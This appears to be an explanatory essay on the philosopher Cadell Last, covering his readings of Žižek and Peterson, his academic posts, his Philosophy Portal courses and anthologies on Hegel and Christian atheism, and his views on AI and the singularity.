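Another of Lacan's terms, the "big Other", is an imagined authority that guarantees everything will make sense. Last's examples include a God who controls everything, an idealised marriage and a utopian state. Žižek thinks love and ethics have to do without such a guarantee. Last finds a similar demand in Peterson, who asks individuals to take responsibility for themselves and not simply leave it to a church.

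Peterson's reply to postmodernism is more practical. He argues that the world can be interpreted in endless ways, but only a few interpretations keep you alive, let you cooperate with the same people for years and get you what you want. Last connects these limits with Lacan's Real because he considers absence and constraint similar notions. I doubt they are similar enough to justify this. Someone who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for food learns of the error by getting sick, but there is no comparable way to learn that you have misread the Real.

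He is less careful with Peterson's complaints about universities. He suggests that the figure of the "straight white man" may be what unites postmodern politics, and cites a 1989 article by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. That article is mainly about American courts that treated race and sex discrimination separately and so overlooked discrimination against black women. To his credit, Last says that the founders of postmodernism never supported anything like today's identity politics.

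### Could the dialectical part be wrong?

Some of Last's argument could be tested. Historians could investigate whether Kurzweil's readers started companies or chose careers because of him, and they might find that he made little difference. Last also predicts that as the singularity approaches, the old unified visions of the world will break down and a growing number of new ones will replace them.

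This sounds plausible to anyone who has spent time online, but he gives no date and no way of counting visions. He also allows that the new visions might together form a higher unity that no single mind could grasp, so the theory would fit either a more divided world or a more united one. Other contributors to the volume that Harper reviewed made claims that were easier to disprove. Dobrolyubov, for example, calculated that a singularity would arrive in 3930, a date that is hard to take seriously, but the calculation could at least be shown to be wrong.

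Most of the rest is interpretation, and Last more or less agrees. He calls the arguments of the *Information* article "speculations" and describes the scheme in *A Reflective Note* as "meant only as an offer". He does propose a test of sorts in the *Information* article, which is that people act on an ideal and then see what it changes. But this measures an idea's influence, and false ideas can be influential too. For example, a preacher's false prediction of the date of the apocalypse may persuade hundreds of people to sell their houses.

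### Vienna, Brussels and a book of conversations

Last began teaching dialectical thinking before he finished his doctorate. In July 2018 he helped start a Summer School of Thinking in Paris, according to *Global Brain Singularity* (BCSSS, 2018). The managing director of the Bertalanffy Center (BCSSS) met him there and invited him to Vienna. On 25 September he presented the thesis in public for the first time, drawing on its first three sections, to nearly thirty people in the room and online. If these sections matched the first three parts of the book, the audience heard mostly about evolution and the commons.

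He returned to the centre from August to December 2019. BCSSS's *Philosopher Cadell Last researches human evolution and the role of subjective problematics* confirms the stay and lists him among the first early-career researchers in a new support programme. The centre called him a visiting scholar, while his organism.earth profile calls the work "postdoctoral research".

According to his own account, which BCSSS published, he drafted a proposal for a long-term research project there and gave four internal lectures, *Systems Science and Subjectivity*, which he planned to turn into a book. One question in the lectures was whether knowledge matches nature or is a means of helping people cooperate. The planned book may be *Systems and Subjects*, a 2023 title listed in his *Sublation Magazine* biography.

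His longest academic post is at the School of Thinking in Brussels, which grew out of the Paris summer school. CLEA's *School of Thinking* describes it as a postgraduate programme at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for professionals who face complex problems. The Bertalanffy Center called him the school's host in 2019, and the school's timetable for April 2026 included two sessions by him on dialectical thinking. These outside sources confirm his role there, though he signed the Žižek and Peterson article as an "Independent Scholar".

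The only sources for his work on psychedelics are his own biographies, which name different organisations. One places him at Psirenity, while the organism.earth profile lists him as Director of Psychedelic Research for New Leaf Canada. These may be two names for one organisation, or he may have held two separate jobs. The biography in Amarque's *Lecture 9* also describes him as a therapist but doesn't mention any clinical training.

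The same lecture was about a book that came out within days of the Springer volume. *Sex, Masculinity, God* (Orosz, Dick and Last, 2020) is a 284-page three-way conversation about sexual energy, male identity and religion, in which the publisher promises "no final answers". The three begin with the division between masculine and feminine and try not to resolve it too quickly, which is Last's dialectical method in a much more personal setting.

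## Philosophy Portal, his online teaching platform

Soon after *Sex, Masculinity, God* came out, Last founded Philosophy Portal, an online platform where dozens of people have joined in similar conversations. It teaches difficult philosophical texts, above all Hegel's, and encourages students to give talks and write chapters about what they have read.

### Nietzsche, then Hegel

In his New Year review of 2024 for Philosophy Portal, Last called the platform "officially a three-year old", so he probably founded it in late 2021. It was running by June 2022, when the podcaster Socrates (2022) linked to its course on Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* in *Cadell Last on Nietzsche, Transhumanism and Story*. So the Hegel course that began in January 2023 was not the platform's first.

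Last has hinted at his reasons. The interview with Socrates covered the importance of reading great thinkers in their own words, and most of the platform's courses work through a single book. In the review, Last complains of a world that is "hyper-immediate and attentionalist" and says he wants to keep thinking on a longer timescale. He seems serious about this, since he published the review with two videos of roughly twelve hours each.

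How Last pays for the platform is less clear. The review gives no prices or income, but it mentions members and course participants, and the anthologies are for sale, so fees and book sales probably cover at least some of the costs. He has also kept a link with the university in Brussels, where researchportal.be lists him as a member of the Centre Leo Apostel from December 2020 with no end date.

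### From a course to a book

In the *Science of Logic*, Hegel tries to derive the basic concepts of thought from one another without assuming any of them at the start. He begins with pure being, which has no qualities, because any quality would already be a further concept. But being without qualities can't be distinguished from nothing. Thinking about either one leads to the other, and Hegel calls this movement becoming. He continues like this for hundreds of pages, through three main parts on being, essence and the concept. Few beginners would get far alone, which is a good reason to offer a course.

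Last's course started in January 2023. According to *Does Hegel Matter or Anti-Matter?*, a notice from What Is Emerging, he planned to introduce Hegel, work through the *Science of Logic* and ask what change in metaphysics might get people past the limits of the Enlightenment. He recruited other lecturers from the "liminal web", a loose online network of writers and podcasters who like big theories of society, psychology and religion. The notice appeared before the course began and addressed readers in the same network, so it is decent evidence only of what he planned to teach.

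A conference called *Logic for the Global Brain* followed later in 2023, and in 2024 the platform released an anthology with the same name. Last thanks seventeen authors for it. The subtitle, "Singular Universality as Perfect Opposition", refers to his argument that we have to think about the universal and the singular together. For example, "human being" is a universal term, but human beings exist only as particular people, and nobody can describe a particular person without using general words. Last hopes the anthology can help create a culture for "a truly global world".

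This is very different from the global brain he studied in Brussels. Heylighen's theory was about how a network gets better at sending problems to the people who can solve them. Hegel's logic might help someone notice that a global culture isn't really universal if it erases every local one, but it can't show which links in a network will strengthen or whether a global brain is forming. Last calls the anthology's logic "indispensable" for the future of philosophy and community building, which seems too strong.

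In the foreword to a later anthology, which P2P Foundation Wiki's *Philosophy Portal Rosy Cross Anthology* reproduces, Last explains how students become authors. Most contributors first take part in courses and conferences, where they hear one another speak. They then read one another's drafts and meet for feedback while they write. He also invites some teachers and professors who have worked with the platform in other ways.

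This gives a student much more than recorded lectures would. Someone could arrive knowing nothing about Hegel and leave with a published chapter that several people had helped to improve. Last calls the process "peer review", but in academic journals that usually means an editor asks outside experts, who are often anonymous, whether a paper should be published. Colleagues who meet regularly to support one another are poorly placed to say that a chapter should be scrapped.

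### A year at The Portal

In 2024 Last ran two new courses and a conference, *Writing for (a) First Cause*, on Lacan's *Écrits*, which he had taught in 2023. The conference had 23 presenters. The first new course was on Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*, which follows the idea of freedom through property, contracts, morality, family life, the economy and the state. This course led to a second conference, *Rosy Cross*, with 16 presenters. Its name comes from Hegel's line about "the rose in the cross of the present", which reflects his view that philosophers should look for the reason in an imperfect world rather than design a perfect one.

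The main addition to the platform that year was The Portal, a live online space with four events a month:

- **Concept Cave** was for discussing fundamental concepts.
- **The Edge** was for ideas that nobody has worked out properly yet.
- **Thought Lab** was a session with an invited thinker.
- **Real Talk** was for members to speak more personally about their intellectual lives.

Last lists 34 guests for the year, including Alenka Zupančič, a Slovenian philosopher whose book *What IS Sex?* he had also taught, and Clément Vidal, who, like Last, had studied under Heylighen. On the platform's YouTube channel, he interviewed academics, including Adrian Johnston and Anna Kornbluh, about their new books. Slavoj Žižek gave a guest lecture and answered questions for the second new course, on Christian atheism.

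### Can an atheist need Christianity?

The platform's course on Christian atheism was its first about a concept instead of a central text. Last hypothesized that modern philosophers have been pursuing a Christian atheist project without knowing it. He sets out the argument in *Žižek's Theopolitics*, a June 2026 post from Philosophy Portal.

The story begins with Kant, who argued that our minds supply the basic forms of experience, such as space, time and causation, so we can't know reality apart from them. Last thinks this brought the death of God into philosophy, because nobody could still appeal to a complete reality that holds everything together. This left a limited human subject, which Last connects with Christ. Later thinkers each took up a different part of the problem: Hegel the Holy Spirit, Marx practical politics, Nietzsche the "overman" who goes beyond humanity, and Freud the family.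 Marx isn't on Last's 2024 list of lectures; Last added him to the story after teaching a course on him in 2025.

In Žižek's more radical version, the God who dies on the cross is the one who was supposed to guarantee that everything would turn out well. The Holy Spirit is the community left behind, which is free and has to look after itself. He thinks this community survived outside the churches, for example in revolutionary parties and psychoanalytic societies. He also thinks atheists who simply deny God tend to keep him as a moral ideal, so a thorough atheist should start from religion and undermine it from within.

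Last builds his own project from this, with three parts: a community without a guarantee, a reality that is incomplete, and speculative thinking. An incomplete reality leaves room for new thought, and new thought keeps the community going. The Portal looks like a small attempt at such a community.

The weakest part is the claim that reality is incomplete, which Last takes from Žižek's reading of quantum mechanics. In that reading, chance is irreducible and even God is deceived. Physicists still disagree about whether chance is irreducible, and some interpretations that fit the same experiments are fully deterministic. Even if it is, we can infer very little from it about how people should live together.

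The history has problems too. Kant thought that theoretical reason could neither prove nor disprove God, but he also argued that morality gives us grounds to believe, so he would not have described his own work as "the death of God". And many revolutionary parties were certain that the course of history guaranteed their victory, which is the kind of guarantee Žižek wants people to do without.

Erik Haines, a contributor to the *Rosy Cross* anthology, objects to Žižek's framework from a Catholic position. In the essay that the P2P Foundation Wiki quotes, he says that revelation is a meeting with a living God and that philosophers can't deduce it. For Catholics, the sacraments also bring about the grace they represent. Haines's objection is unlikely to persuade atheists, since they don't believe the meeting took place.

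His other, better objection is that Christian atheism has limited room for traditions outside Christianity. In Last's account of Žižek, Christ is the realisation of what all religions point towards, which makes Buddhism and Islam incomplete versions of a Christian idea. This makes Christian atheism an awkward starting point for a global culture.

### Marx, Belfast and the *Rosy Cross*

Last's plans for 2025 began with a course on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, which he chose Terence Blake to teach. He also planned to reorganise The Portal around month-long collaborations with other groups. In the platform's newsletter that summer, Last (2025) announced a June programme on "gothic capitalism" with Revol Press, a course called *Early Marx 101* from 9 June, and a philosophical sharing circle on sex and society from 9 July.

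The platform also started meeting in person, including at Wake, a five-day festival in Belfast named after the Irish funeral custom. Peter Rollins, who runs it, is a writer whose "pyrotheology" asks people to build communities around doubt and loss instead of shared belief. Rollins's 2025 programme, in *Philosophy Portal and Everyday Analysis*, gave the platform three mornings, from 29 April to 1 May, for a course on radical theology with discussions and small groups. Last also opened the festival's talks in a conversation with Rollins.

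He returned to the festival in 2026, when a ticket cost $600, according to Rollins's *Wake 2026*. This time Rollins's programme scheduled him for a single ninety-minute session on the afternoon of 21 May. He devoted June at The Portal to the new *Rosy Cross* anthology.

Last's books from these years are closely connected with the teaching:

- ***Enter the Alien*** (2022) is an anthology on Hegel that Last made with O. G. Rose, the joint pen name of Daniel and Michelle Garner. Rose and Last (2022), in *Enter the Alien Thinking As 21st Century Hegel*, start from the idea that science and global communications have produced an "alien world", and use Hegel to think about it.
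- ***Systems and Subjects*** (2023) is about the foundations of science and philosophy. When Last discussed its themes on the RSam Podcast, he approached systems theory and the human subject through Hegel, Heidegger, Lacan and Žižek.
- ***Logic for the Global Brain*** (2024) is the anthology that came out of the *Science of Logic* course.
- ***Real Speculations*** was out by May 2025. Its introduction is called "Dialecticising New Atheism", an interesting subject for someone who once wrote for the Richard Dawkins Foundation.
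- ***Rosy Cross*** (2026), which he edited with Daniel Garner, has 23 authors and took three years. Half of it is about politics and half about Christianity.

The political half of *Rosy Cross* returns to the commons, which Last had proposed in 2017 without explaining how to create it. Michel Bauwens, the founder of the P2P Foundation, thinks that people who produce and share things together can change society without the class struggle that Marx expected. Joris De Kelver, who works with a housing cooperative in Belgium, has a more practical view. He told Last that cooperatives tend to appear when markets and states fail to provide basics such as food and housing. The hard part is dealing with conflict among members, who have to give up their utopian picture of life after capitalism. De Kelver's account is more useful than most of the theory, although a housing cooperative is far smaller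 than a planetary commons.

### AI and "staying with the lack"

Last still talks about the singularity, but he now says more about how to live through it than about when it will arrive. In the 2022 interview, he and Socrates found both similarities and differences between Nietzsche's overman and the transhuman, a person who uses technology to escape biological limits. The overman has to create values after the death of God, and living longer or thinking faster wouldn't give a person those values.

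In May 2025 he discussed AI with the podcaster Michael Garfield. Garfield's summary, *Self-Actualization in the Global Brain with Cadell Last of Philosophy Portal*, lists topics including the "domestication" of human beings by AI and institutions, relationships that are partly physical and partly virtual, and the need for generations to learn from each other. They also discussed how to defend culture in social systems that recognise only what they can measure.

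Domestication is a striking word for an anthropologist to use, because farmers made animals tamer by breeding them over many generations, and AI hasn't done anything like that to people. The word works well enough as a metaphor for dependence. A person who lets software choose their route, their news and their replies to friends may slowly lose the habit of choosing.

Last proposes "staying with the lack" and "working the cracks in being" as ways to keep our agency in a highly automated world. The idea of lack comes from Lacan, who thought that people desire because something is always missing and that no object ever fills the gap. If Lacan is right, a machine that instantly supplies whatever we ask for won't satisfy us, and it may stop us from finding out what we wanted. Someone who stays with the lack puts up with boredom or loneliness for a while before using the machine.

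This is reasonable advice, and people can follow it without accepting the rest of Lacan. But it only helps with the AI that people choose to use. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant's attitude to desire makes no difference. Last's earlier question about who owns the machines matters more in such cases, and personal discipline can't settle it.

One of his two chapters in *Rosy Cross* is about the "technocapital singularity", in which technology and capitalism drive each other towards a radical break. In it he argues against Nick Land, a British philosopher who thinks this process will leave humans behind. Last contrasts Land's philosophy of "exit" with what he calls Hegel's philosophy of love. According to Last, Land sees no ethical difference between a subject who confronts death and one who doesn't, while Hegel sees a very great one. Last seems to side with Hegel.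 In Hegel's story of the master and the servant, the servant's fear for his life shakes him out of everything he had taken for granted, which helps him become free.

If Hegel is right, a person who could never die, or an AI that someone could always restore from a backup, might lack something important for ethics. In 2014, Last mostly looked forward to radically longer lives, but he now treats immortality as a "political challenge". The evidence that facing death improves people is mixed, though. Soldiers often face death, and some come home gentler and others more brutal.

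The psychotherapist Eliot Rosenstock criticises Land more directly in the same anthology. In Last's summary, Land regards the human body as an inefficient way of moving through the universe and concludes that post-human intelligence is destined to replace it. Rosenstock calls this lazy thinking and suspects that the "techno-nerd schtick" hides a wish to dominate. This suspicion doesn't refute Land, but Rosenstock is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. People still walk even though cars are faster. But cars did replace most horses, so the gap in Land's argument doesn't rule out the future he predicts.

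### A small circle

Outside sources confirm that the platform exists, that it ran courses on Nietzsche and Hegel, and that it taught at Wake. Nobody outside it seems to have published enrolment figures or an assessment of the teaching. The best clue to its size is its newsletter, where twelve posts from May to July 2025 had between 4 and 19 reactions each. Most readers never react to posts, so the audience must be larger than that, but it does not appear to be a mass following.

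Most of the attention comes from people who also take part. Garfield invited Last onto his show soon after being a guest on Last's. Bauwens wrote a chapter for the anthology that his foundation's wiki describes, and Haines criticised a book he had himself contributed to. Žižek and Zupančič are much better known than the platform, so their visits suggest that they thought its audience worth their time, but the visits aren't evidence of how well Last teaches.

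Many of the people named in Last's review took part more than once. *Logic for the Global Brain* has seventeen authors, ten of whom spoke at one or both of the 2024 conferences, and half of the presenters at *Rosy Cross* had spoken at *Writing for (a) First Cause*. People rarely give that much free time to Hegel and Lacan unless they find it worthwhile. The review doesn't include the number of people who dropped out of courses.
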